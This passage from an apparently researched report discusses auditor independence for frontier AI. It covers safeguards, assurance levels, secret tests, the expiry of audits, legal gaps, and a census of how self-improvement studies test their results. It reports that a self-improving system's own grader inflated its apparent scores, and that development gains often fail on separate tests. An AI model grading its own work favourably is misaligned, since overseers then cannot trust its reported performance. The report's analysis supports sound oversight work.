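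Brundage and colleagues discuss this dependence in detail. They say that payment must not depend on the result, but consider this insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They recommend several further safeguards:

- Lead auditors should own no shares in the company under audit, and others on the team should disclose theirs.
- People who move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, should observe a waiting period.
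- Standard contract terms should make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- An oversight body should inspect the auditors' work and be able to withdraw their accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but a specialist auditor may find this hard to meet because so few companies build the most advanced models. The researchers therefore call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, though that doesn't make their concern about payment less plausible.

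Their paper defines four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and the second requires more access to internal information and less reliance on the company's own statements. The fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. One obstacle is that auditors need to test a model without showing the company their questions, while the company needs to protect the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure system that meets both needs, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

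Until such systems work at full scale, an embedded evaluator who runs secret tests on the company's computers may reveal the tests to the company. It therefore seems sensible to divide the work. Embedded evaluators could examine logs, incidents and internal models, where closeness helps most, while a separate auditor keeps the secret tests and never discusses their contents with them. Ideally, a third party would appoint and pay both. This arrangement would cost more, and the separate auditor would still depend on the company for access to the model.

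Audit conclusions should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which version and settings each conclusion applies to, and want the conclusion to become invalid when something important changes. The shop's agent may rewrite its instructions many times between yearly audits, so last year's certificate could be for a version that is no longer in use.

Ghanem and Al-Bander show that existing law deals mainly with control. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence doesn't cover shared models or the quality of the evidence. The EU's AI Act lets some developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems and requires others to use an outside body. It requires automatic logs but doesn't require developers to protect them from later changes. Its main duties for high-risk systems start only in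 December 2027 and August 2028. A company could therefore satisfy the independence rules of either law with an auditing model that has the same blind spots as the system it audits.

### How often do studies keep selection and testing apart?

An outside auditor's work is much easier if the developer has kept some tasks out of the development process. Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted how often this happens in research on self-improvement. They searched a large preprint server for papers that mention recursive self-improvement and found 173 by mid-October 2026, of which 114 had run and evaluated a loop. Here is how the 90 that call their own systems self-improving tested the result:

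| Final test | Studies |
|---|---|
| On tasks that had played no part in any selection | 54 |
| On tasks that had also guided some selection | 14 |
| On unused tasks for only part of the main result | 5 |
| Relation to selection not stated | 8 |
| No test beyond the development tasks | 9 |

The first row is the 60% figure from the start of this report. Only 20 of the 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each outcome separately. For most of the others, therefore, a reader can't tell whether a second run would also have produced a gain.

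In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers reported that gains during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. For example, the Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its development, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. A reader who saw only the first result would expect too much, although inflated development scores may not fully explain the gap, because the other benchmarks contain different kinds of task.

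The choice of grader also affects the result. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's theorem-proving agent appeared to outscore a system designed by people when the scoring panel included a grader from the Red Queen Gödel Machine itself. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, with 4.03 for the agent and 4.08 for the system designed by people.

The census is probably too favourable, since the 60% falls to 45% in the sample that people checked. When the human coder and the AI assistant disagreed about a study in that sample, a third reader who didn't know whose answer was whose agreed with the human in 174 of 177 cases. But the 45% is based on only 22 self-described self-improving systems, so the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 65%. Two or more separately tested runs were also less common in the sample, at 14% compared with 22% in the census.

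The search missed similar work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and a study may have included checks that its paper doesn't mention. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recorded which tasks and graders each study used, but not who controlled the test. We therefore can't tell from the census how many of these results an outside auditor has confirmed.
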